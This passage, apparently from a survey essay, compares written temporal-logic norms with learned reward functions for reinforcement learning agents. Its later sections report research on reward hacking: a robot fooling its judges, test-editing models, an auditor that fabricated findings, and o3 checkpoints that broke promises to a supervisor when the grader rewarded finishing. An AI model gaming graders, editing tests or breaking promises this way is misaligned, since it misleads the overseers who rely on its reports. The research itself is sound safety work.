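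If we ignore the small penalty for each step, buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it is worth 60 − 100c, where c is the chance of getting caught, if a thief who gets caught still keeps the trinket's value. Stealing therefore has the higher value whenever c is below 0.3, and an agent that learns by trial and error will learn to steal. If we then apply IRL to this agent's behaviour as an example of good behaviour, the inferred reward function will favour stealing, and an agent trained on it will steal too.

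A larger penalty would help only if it were large enough for the actual chance of getting caught, c. With a penalty of P, the agent does better by stealing whenever c is below 30/P, so a shop that catches one thief in a hundred needs a penalty of more than 3,000. The norm G((*leave* ∧ *holding*) → *paid*) forbids leaving with a trinket that the agent hasn't paid for, whatever the value of c.

Arnold and colleagues admit that bad examples are a problem for every method that learns from observed behaviour, including those that infer norms. They object to IRL specifically because its results are opaque, which makes it hard to correct the agent afterwards, for example by talking to it. Norms can be bad too, whether people write them or a method infers them, but someone who reads one that permits stealing can delete it. The same preference is much harder to spot in the parameters of a reward function.

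### Norms first, reward second

Arnold and colleagues propose a standard form for norms that extend over time:

G(C → duty)

C is the activating condition, a statement about the present step, and the duty can be any temporal logic formula. In the ward rule, C is *in_A* and the duty is ¬*in_B* W *disinfect*. In simpler norms, such as "if the light is red, stop", the duty concerns only the present step.

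Their full notation also marks each duty as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. LTL has no operators for this, and Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), note that no LTL formula faithfully expresses an obligation. One difference is that people can break an obligation and still be bound by it, whereas a single violation makes G(C → duty) false for the whole run. After that, an agent whose only goal is to satisfy the formula has no reason to comply.

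The proposal for combining norms with rewards is to put the norms first. The agent finds the policies that best satisfy the norms, and maximises reward only among those. If φ is the conjunction of all the norms, there are two steps:

1. Keep the policies with the highest probability of satisfying φ.
2. From these, choose the one with the highest expected return.

Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of nine squares and two goals. The goal in the upper-left corner is easier to reach and may have the higher reward, but a norm forbids going there. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent goes there anyway, while an agent that puts the norm first learns the best route to the other goal. The designer doesn't have to work out how large a penalty would be enough, as they would with the kitchen penalty in the flat.

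However, under a strict ordering, no amount of reward can make up for even a tiny loss of compliance. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. If the chance of a collision is zero in the garage and one in a million on the road, the car never leaves the garage. They prefer a weaker ordering, in which a large gain on a less important objective can outweigh a small loss on a more important one. This lets the car leave the garage, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a trade-off that the strict ordering avoids. Norms can also conflict, and the agent then needs priorities among them.

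### A counterexample with three states

Arnold and colleagues also argue that IRL cannot capture norms that depend on the past, even if every demonstration is perfect. They consider two norms:

- G(*p* → X(*q* ∧ X *r*)): whenever *p* is true, *q* must be true at the next step and *r* at the step after that.
- G(*s* → X(*q* ∧ X ¬*r*)): whenever *s* is true, *q* must be true at the next step and *r* must be false at the step after that.

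The environment has three states. Here s0, s1 and s2 are names of states, not positions in a run.

| State | True propositions | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | *p* | a0, which leads to s1 |
| s1 | *q* | a1, which leads to s2, and a2, which leads to s0 |
| s2 | *r*, *s* | a0, which leads to s1 |

The agent starts in s0, where *p* is true. When it moves to s1, the first norm requires *r* to be true at the next step, so the agent must take a1 to s2, where *s* is true. When it returns to s1, the second norm requires *r* to be false at the next step, so the agent must take a2 to s0, and the cycle repeats. To comply, the agent has to alternate between a1 and a2 at s1.

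A standard IRL method infers a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. For any such reward, at least one optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, so it always takes the same action at s1. According to Arnold and colleagues, any such policy breaks the norms 50 percent of the time, and choosing randomly does no better.

The 50 percent figure is too low for deterministic policies. If the agent's last choice at s1 was a1, it comes back from s2 and must now choose a2. If its last choice was a2, it comes back from s0 and must now choose a1. After the first visit, it therefore breaks a norm exactly when it repeats its previous choice. If it picks a1 with probability x on each visit, its long-run violation rate at s1 is

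(1 − x)² + x²

The lowest possible rate is 0.5, when x = 0.5, and the rate at x = 0.7 is 0.58. A policy that always takes a1 complies only on its first visit to s1, and one that always takes a2 breaks a norm on every visit. The correct figures make the example stronger.

The claim that no Markov reward captures the norms also needs a small qualification. Let A be the discounted reward for taking a1 and returning to s1, and B the discounted reward for taking a2 and returning to s1. Both round trips take two steps. Starting from s1, the returns are:

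- always a1: A / (1 − γ²)
- always a2: B / (1 − γ²)
- alternating, starting with a1: (A + γ²B) / (1 − γ⁴)

The third return is a weighted average of the first two, with weights 1/(1 + γ²) and γ²/(1 + γ²). It can therefore equal the larger of them only if A = B, in which case every policy has the same return. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes alternating optimal, but also constant violation. No Markov reward on these three states gives the compliant agent a higher return than every non-compliant agent.

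### What one remembered bit changes

The problem disappears if the agent remembers which state it was in before s1. This splits s1 into two states, "s1 from s0" and "s1 from s2". The reward can then be 1 for taking a1 in the first or a2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. Alternating then earns 1 on every visit to s1, and any other behaviour earns less. This reward is Markov on the four states, and a stationary policy can maximise it. IRL could in principle recover a reward like this from good demonstrations.

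Arnold and colleagues anticipate this reply. They call the repair "moral splitting", because it separates states that differ only in morally relevant history. The alternative, "moral grouping", starts with the agent's full history and merges the cases that are morally alike. In their view, both processes come from outside IRL, so IRL is not enough by itself. They add that an agent prepared for every conceivable norm would have to remember its entire history, so it would never be in the same state twice and IRL would have nothing to generalise from.

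An agent following a fixed list of LTL norms doesn't need to remember its entire past, because finite-state machines can track the norms. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) build such a machine from each formula and run it alongside the environment. This amounts to automatic moral splitting, in which the formula determines which parts of the past to remember.

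So the counterexample shows that someone or something has to decide what the reward may depend on, which standard IRL takes as given, but it doesn't show that rewards can't express norms about the past. A written norm is one way to make this decision, but a designer could also add the previous state by hand or train a neural network with its own memory. Written norms also need outside help, since someone has to choose the propositions *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* and build detectors for them. The reply that the repair comes from outside IRL is correct, but it is a much stronger objection to IRL on its own than to a learned reward combined with memory.

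### Attaching penalties to norms

Arnold and colleagues proposed a combined system but did not build it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents an early method of this general kind. The agent learns its task using one set of features, and an authority uses a different set to write formulas in finite-trace LTL or a related logic. The agent earns extra reward for satisfying the formulas.

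Neufeld and colleagues point out that rewarding compliance can go wrong with conditional norms. An agent complies with "if the light is red, stop" whenever the light is green, so it may prolong its run to keep collecting the reward. They therefore write formulas that describe violations and penalise the agent for each violation. For a norm whose duty concerns only the present step, the violation formula is F(C ∧ ¬duty), where C is the norm's condition. The monitor resets after each violation, so the agent is also penalised for the next one and has a reason to keep complying after it has broken a norm.

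They also compute how large the penalties must be to guarantee that the norms take priority. Even for two norms in a small grid game about a travelling merchant, this computation took about 2.5 hours and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

That method would be infeasible in Pac-Man, so in the 2026 experiments Neufeld and colleagues searched for suitable penalties by training agents with different penalty values. With a norm against eating ghosts, one type of agent went from eating about 3.7 ghosts per game to fewer than 0.01. Its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so the lost ghosts more than account for the drop. The agent otherwise played well, winning 93% of its games, up from 84%.

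### HAVA: written rules and learned customs

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) divides norms into two groups. People write the safety and legal norms as rules, while the system learns social norms, such as how sharply drivers usually accelerate, from data. The rules are mandatory, so if the agent chooses an action they forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted action instead. The agent can violate the social norms, but this lowers its "reputation", a number w between 0 and 1.

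After each action, the system calculates a score δ, which is 1 if the action follows both groups of norms and falls towards 0 as the action departs further from either. It then updates the reputation:

new w = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A violation can therefore destroy the agent's reputation at once, while good behaviour restores it gradually. A smaller α makes recovery slower. Going from 0 back to 1 takes 15 good actions with α at 0.5 and 45 with α at 0.1. The system multiplies positive rewards by the new w and negative rewards by 2 − w, so an agent with a poor reputation earns less and loses more. It also adds w to the agent's state, which provides the memory this reward requires.

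The social norms don't take strict priority. In a small grid world where a norm forbids walking on the lawn, Varys and colleagues compare three routes to a goal. With α at 10, the route that violates the norm most has a return of 86, compared with 67 for the route that avoids the lawn. The lawn-avoiding route is the best of the three only when α is 1.2 or lower. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty for walking on the lawn but still has to find a suitable α.

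The main experiment uses a traffic simulator. A car has to cross a busy junction, giving way to another vehicle, and earns more reward for driving faster. The simulated human drivers take 217 to 225 time steps.

| Agent | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | about 150 steps | Obeys the rules but accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 160 steps | Accelerates like the human drivers, then crosses without giving way |
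| Both (HAVA, α = 0.1) | about 225 steps | Waits at the junction, much like the human drivers |

The reward for speed pushed each of the first two agents towards whatever its norms didn't prevent. A statistical test found no significant difference between HAVA's behaviour and the human drivers' (p = 0.42), although that doesn't prove they are the same. The test was also fairly easy, because the "human" data came from the same driving model that supplied most of the rules, so the two groups of norms were largely compatible from the start. Varys and colleagues also tried α at 10 and 0.5, which gave crossing times of around 200 steps, before choosing the value that matched the human drivers.

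HAVA's rules take only the current state and return the permitted actions. They can express a speed limit, but expressing the ward rule would require adding the state of that rule's monitor to the agent's state.

### Pinocchio: norms with exceptions

Many norms have exceptions, and people disagree about when they apply. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a system that handles this through structured arguments. Each interested party has an "avatar", a model of the arguments it would make about a norm. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a self-driving taxi stops there. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The police avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the exemption. The norm therefore applies, and the system records a violation.

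During training, the agent learns two separate estimates for each action: how many violations to expect and how much reward to expect. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi wants to pick up a nearby customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
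| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. It applies the norms-first rule to each action, using a count of violations instead of the probability of satisfying a formula. Alcaraz recommends against combining the estimates of violations and reward into a single score, because a large enough reward could then justify breaking a norm. An optional tolerance allows a few expected violations, and an agent with a tolerance of one took a short cut across the pavement.

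Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. In the basic version, the trained taxi broke no norms and earned a reward of 77, when the most it could earn without violations was 79. In a second version, which removed the penalty for waiting while the taxi was empty, it again broke no norms and earned the maximum of 140.5. But it did so by waiting until evening to collect its passenger, which exploited an exception that let a taxi with a passenger speed in the evening because it counted as late.

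Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent deliberately brings about an exception to a norm and then takes advantage of it. Putting norms first doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't broken any norm as written. It may even encourage norm avoidance, since the agent can only get the extra reward without a violation by creating an exception.

The thesis proposes three remedies, all of which track whether the agent caused the exception. Alcaraz compared them on six small test cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late, so a tram that only maximises reward waits to pick up more passengers, becomes late and then speeds. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six cases, while agents using the three remedies did so in four, five and all six. The most successful remedy requires the designer to label the agent's goals,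 and the thesis defines what counts as correct in each case.

These systems only partly deliver the explanations and corrections that Arnold and colleagues wanted. HAVA's written rules can be inspected, but in the traffic experiment its social norms are encoded in a neural network. Alcaraz suggests removing the avatars after training, to protect the parties' private information, and reconnecting them if there is an accident. Investigators could then see which norms applied, but the agent's choice would still come from its learned estimates.

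An operator can switch the Pinocchio agent's existing norms on or off. In tests, the taxi obeyed the speeding ban when it was switched on despite an exception. Adding a new norm requires more training, because the agent has never learned what would violate it. Neufeld and colleagues' merchant has similar limits. It learns a separate estimate for each norm, so it can drop or restore a norm it was trained on without retraining. In one test, the merchant left the first tree alone while a ban on cutting wood was in force, then took wood from the second once a permission came into effect. It had been trained on both the ban and the permission.

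## The case for learning a reward function

Experts can write down a norm only after they notice it and find words for it. Supporters of learned rewards think written norms capture a small part of what experts care about, and that experts' judgements of actual behaviour capture much more.

A nurse who watches the hospital robot can say at once that it passed too close to a frail patient, but might struggle to define "too close" beforehand. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast, automatic intuitions drive most ethical judgements in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add that people often need slower reasoning when their emotions conflict. If Haidt is mostly right, asking the nurse to judge some of the robot's runs captures the nurse's norms more accurately than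 asking the nurse to write formulas.

Rules can also be too rigid. The rule G ¬*public_lift* usually makes sense, but not when the staff lift has broken down and a surgeon is waiting for the sample. The hospital could add an exception for emergencies, then another for fire drills, but a different hospital would need a different list.

Formulas also leave out any consideration that nobody thinks to list. The four hospital formulas don't cover noise, drip stands or corridors that an emergency team might need, so a run that knocks over a drip stand can still satisfy all of them. Adding more formulas would help only with the considerations that somebody remembers. A reward function fitted to experts' judgements can capture anything that affects those judgements, even if no expert mentions it, provided the program's data contain some trace of it.

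### From demonstrations to comparisons

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) included inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in their research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Arnold and colleagues were responding to this suggestion. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the reward it infers.

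A robot that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn from people's morning routines would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. IRL also assumes that the demonstrator is doing the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. Efficient demonstrations teach poorly, because a good teacher takes time to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the result is undrinkable.

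Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human. Nobody has to specify that the human should teach or that the robot should learn, because both increase the reward they share.

In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

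| The human makes | The robot infers | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | staples are worth more, perhaps much more | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| one of each | the two are worth about the same | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

An expert working alone would make two staples, because 1.02 is more than 1. By giving up 0.02, the human gives the robot information worth 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations are not, in general, part of the best joint strategy. They found the same in a navigation task. The robot learned little from the expert's route except where the highest reward was, while a route designed for teaching showed it both points of high reward and gave it a better estimate of the reward overall.

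In this framework, "never use the public lift" would be strong evidence about θ, and the robot could still learn that the hospital makes exceptions. But planning with uncertainty about θ is hard because the robot has to consider every combination of world state and possible reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that requires less from the human. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. The person then compares clips of the agent's new behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, without anyone demonstrating or defining a backflip.

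Developers now routinely train language models on comparisons, often judged by another language model. They also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Learned rewards are still opaque, as Arnold and colleagues complained. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that these rewards rarely correspond to explicit values, and try to fix this by learning a separate reward for each named value, along with weights for how much each person cares about each value. They tested the method in a firefighting simulation and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. People can read the weights, but they still have to check that each reward measures the value it is named after.

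### Turning choices into numbers

Let R(A) be the total reward that the model gives to run A. The usual assumption is that people choose the run with the higher reward more often, but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every run changes nothing.

| Gap R(A) − R(B) | Probability of preferring A |
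|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 99% |
| 6.9 | 99.9% |

Fitting the reward model means adjusting R to make people's choices as probable as possible. The program does this by minimising the sum of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When the person chose A, the comparison pushes A's reward up relative to B's with a strength of 1 − P. The push is 0.27 when the gap between the two rewards is 1, and only 0.001 when the gap is 6.9. If experts never chose a run with a violation, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, but the push weakens as the gap grows, and training stops at a finite value.

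Suppose that experts compare pairs of hospital runs that differ only in whether the robot rides the public lift, and choose the run without the ride 999 times out of 1,000. The fitted penalty for a ride is then ln 999, or about 6.9. Suppose they also prefer a run with one extra delivery 73% of the time, which gives each delivery a reward of 1. A run with one lift ride and seven extra deliveries scores 7 − 6.9 = 0.1 more than a run with neither, so a robot that maximises this reward will take the lift if that allows it to make seven extra deliveries.

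### Is a price an advantage?

Supporters of learned rewards think people usually want a finite penalty for breaking a rule, since few rules are absolute. A self-driving car that is forbidden any risk of collision can end up never leaving its garage. If a collision instead carries a penalty of 10,000 and a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the expected penalty is 0.01, so the car should make the trip if its value is 1.

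Critics reply that the hospital said "never", but the learned reward function only penalises the lift ride. The experts could try to fix this by comparing a run with the seven deliveries and the lift ride to a run with neither. If they again reject the lift ride 999 times out of 1,000, the penalty rises to about 13.9, and the robot needs fourteen extra deliveries to justify the ride. If rewards add up, enough deliveries will outweigh any finite penalty.

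A robot that can make only twelve deliveries in a shift can't gain enough reward to offset a penalty of 13.9, so in practice a high enough penalty can work as a ban. This holds only when the violation is certain. A 10% chance of having to use the lift carries an expected penalty of 1.39, which two deliveries outweigh.

The penalty of 6.9 reflects how consistently the experts chose, not how serious they think the violation is. They might be just as consistent about a robot that bumps harmlessly into a wall as about one that infects a patient, and both violations would then get the same penalty. One careless answer in every hundred would reduce the penalty to 4.6. Christiano and colleagues allow for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the model never predicts more than 95% agreement, and 94.9% agreement implies a penalty of 6.8. So the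 penalty depends partly on what the designer assumes about human error.

The best remedy is to ask experts about the trade-off directly. If they are evenly split between a run with no lift ride and a run with a lift ride and fifty extra deliveries, the penalty for a lift ride equals the reward for fifty deliveries. This holds however careless the experts are, as long as their mistakes favour neither run. The method works well for rules that experts are willing to trade off. If they reject the lift ride for any number of extra deliveries, they mean "never", and a separate rule expresses that better than a very large penalty.

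### When several rewards fit

A learner can infer even less about the size of a penalty from demonstrations. In the flat, where the discount factor is 0.9, the robot takes the corridor whenever the kitchen penalty is above 0.09, so a demonstration of the corridor route fits penalties of 0.1 and 100 equally well.

The difference would matter in a larger flat. Suppose the kitchen route still takes two moves but the corridor route takes ten, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot takes the kitchen route, which has a return of 0.8. With a penalty of 100, it still takes the corridor. IRL methods use additional criteria to choose among the rewards that fit. For example, some pick the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But we can't tell from such a criterion which penalty the demonstrator had in mind.

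Comparisons help because the designer can choose what to ask. Anyone who compares the ten-move corridor route with the kitchen short cut provides evidence about which penalty is right. Cooperative IRL goes further by keeping all the candidate rewards in play until the human's behaviour separates them. Neither approach says much about situations that resemble nothing in the data, and these include the dangerous cases for which Arnold and colleagues wanted written norms. (Their counterexample about norms that depend on the past raises a separate problem.)

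### When the model of the human is wrong

Suppose the person took the corridor because the kitchen door was stuck. A program without that information will wrongly infer a penalty for going through the kitchen. Every method of learning rewards needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and a wrong assumption produces a wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect users to violate the usual assumption of expert demonstrations, because people behave differently when they want to teach than when they just want to finish the task.

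Many methods allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming that they usually, but not always, choose good actions. This deals with random mistakes but not with mistakes that everyone makes. OpenAI described a mistake of the second kind in its 2017 post on the work with Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have confirmed the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped the judges see depth.

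Supporters of learned rewards can fairly answer that written rules also depend on a model of the human, because a translator has to guess what the expert meant. Menghi and colleagues' two specialists often chose different patterns even for requirements they both found clear. But a second reader can find a mistake in a formula by reading it, whereas finding the mistake in the grasping robot's reward required somebody to watch the robot and realise what it was doing.

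### Agents that exploit the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Learning the reward from people is supposed to prevent such mistakes, since a person who sees the robot dumping dirt will prefer almost anything else. But the reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find behaviour that isn't. (Formulas can have loopholes too.)

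Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model in advance and then stopped collecting comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. They solved this by continuing to ask people about the agent's behaviour as it changed. This works as long as people can recognise bad behaviour.

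The form of the question also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They began with two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, one for how concerning the findings were and the other for whether the auditor had found a behaviour planted in the target. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

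Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and a reward based on these comparisons was harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, so that the auditor wouldn't raise too many false alarms. The trained auditor, based on Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. The comparisons helped, but the designers could fix the first two failures only after noticing them.

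### Learning to please the grader

An agent might also learn to seek the grader's approval, whatever behaviour earns it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

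Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish following the grader from following users by changing what a model believes each prefers. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. They avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

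They first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly on average than the earliest one. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. Results for conflicts between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

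In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
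| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Anyone who tested the late checkpoint only under the second condition would think it was very honest. The hospital robot's avoidance of the public lift would be equally unreliable if it depended on the robot's estimate of what its grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than those methods.

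The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the method needs adjusting. The evidence so far shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it usually does.

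The problem also arises with rewards that aren't learned from people. Højmark and colleagues count any automated process that scores the model as a grader, and the unit tests that Redwood's models cheated on were ordinary programs. A monitor that penalises an agent during training for breaking an LTL formula is also a grader, so writing the norms explicitly doesn't remove the risk if the agent learns them through a reward.

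*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies why such tendencies spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its runs, and these runs earn an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the rest. If a round of training makes each run more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share rises to 0.16/0.56, or about 29%, even though thinking about the grader was not itself rewarded. The paper constructed an example in which a trait was correlated with reward but not directly rewarded, and the equation closely tracked the trait's level. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread.

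*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it across several training set-ups and models. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a simple mathematical model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even a strategy that is very rare at first can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

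This would be awkward for supporters of learned rewards, because varied training is also the natural way to rule out rewards that fit only a few situations. A robot trained in one flat might learn any kitchen penalty above 0.09, and training it in a hundred flats would narrow the range. But if the hypothesis is right, training in those hundred flats would also favour a robot that works out what its grader wants in each one.

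## Which preferences a formula or a reward can express

An expert may want something that no formula can express, or that no reward can express. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective to find these gaps. The 17 include LTL, Markov rewards, reward machines and limit-average reward, which scores a policy by its average reward per step over an infinitely long run, without discounting. The others include combinations of several rewards, rewards with a term for how random the policy is, and abstract formalisms such as "any function that gives each trajectory a number".

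The comparison is about rankings of policies. An objective ranks all the stationary policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. LTL, for example, ranks them by their probability of satisfying a formula. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Subramani and colleagues settle this question by proof for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms. Three of their examples separate the four formalisms above:

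| Ranking | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL | Limit-average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed behaviours in strict order | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Never leaving a safe state is best, and everything else ties | no | no | yes | yes |
| One opening move is better, and the runs are identical afterwards | yes | yes | yes | no |

Markov rewards also fail on alternating behaviour like that in Arnold and colleagues' counterexample, which LTL and reward machines can express.

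### Two scores for three policies

Suppose a robot can wait against the wall, in the middle of the lobby or in the doorway, and the expert prefers these in that order. Nothing in the lobby is random, so each of the three policies produces exactly one trajectory, which a formula scores as either 0 or 1. To rank the wall above the middle, the formula must give the wall 1 and the middle 0, but to rank the middle above the doorway, it must give the middle 1. No formula can do both, but rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step produce the full ranking.

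When outcomes are random, an LTL formula can score each choice by the probability of satisfying the formula, so scores are no longer limited to 0 and 1. If three routes reach the lab with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, F *at_lab* ranks them in that order, with no ties. But all runs that violate the formula still count the same. If we join the four hospital formulas with "and", a run that breaks only the ward rule scores 0, the same as a run that breaks all four.

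### Where a formula's value jumps

In another of Subramani and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay in a safe state or leave it for good. The agent could be a robot on a landing beside an open staircase. At each step, its policy sends it over the edge with probability α, and it can never climb back up. The formula is G ¬*fallen*. If α is 0, the robot satisfies the formula with certainty. If α is even slightly above 0, the robot will eventually fall with probability 1, so the formula's value drops straight to 0.

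The table compares this with a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays on the landing, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| α | Probability of satisfying G ¬*fallen* | Discounted return | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted return changes gradually for every discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the first 100 account for less than 0.003% of the total weight, and a small enough α makes a fall during those first 100 steps as unlikely as we like. The same argument applies to a reward machine, which adds memory but still discounts and has only finitely many rewards.

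No Markov reward or reward machine can express the preferences of an expert who ranks "never falls" first and regards all the other policies as equally bad. The return changes continuously with α, so if every policy with α above 0 has the same return, the policy with α at 0 must have that return too.

I doubt many experts would want it, though, since it treats falling immediately and falling after a million steps as equally bad. A discounted reward can still make "never falls" strictly best, which matters most. The jump also depends on runs being infinite. If every run lasts 100 steps, the robot avoids falling about 90% of the time when α is 0.001 and 37% of the time when it is 0.01, so the formula's value also changes gradually.

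The difference matters more in practice when taking a risk brings some benefit, as it does for the self-driving car in its garage. A finite penalty permits the risk once it is small enough, but the infinite-trace formula never does. The jump also makes formulas harder to learn from, because an agent that still explores at random scores 0 no matter how careful it has become.

### Why averages ignore the beginning

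Limit-average reward can express the staircase ranking, but it can't distinguish policies that differ for only finitely many steps. Suppose a robot takes either the north or the south corridor to its dock and then stays there forever. If the two corridors differ in reward by d, their averages over N steps differ by d/N, which shrinks to 0 as N grows, so every limit-average reward gives the two policies the same value. A Markov reward of 1 for entering the north corridor distinguishes them, and so does the formula F *north*.

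For the hospital, this means that a robot that infects a patient on its first day and then works perfectly forever has the same average as one that never infects anybody. An average suits goals about long-term performance, such as deliveries per hour, but not rules that a robot must never break.

### Preferences that no score for trajectories can express

All four formalisms are special cases of a more general one, which assigns any number to each trajectory and ranks policies by the expected value of that number. Subramani and colleagues show that a single Markov reward is equally expressive if we may apply an arbitrary function to each trajectory's return (its total discounted reward) before averaging over trajectories. This works because the return can encode the whole trajectory. Suppose an environment has nine possible transitions, numbered 0 to 8, the reward for each transition is its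 number, and the discount factor is 0.1. A return of 3.1415… then means that the agent made transitions 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and so on, and the function can assign that trajectory any value. This would need infinite precision, so Subramani and colleagues caution against giving the result much practical significance.

Two kinds of preference are beyond even this general formalism.

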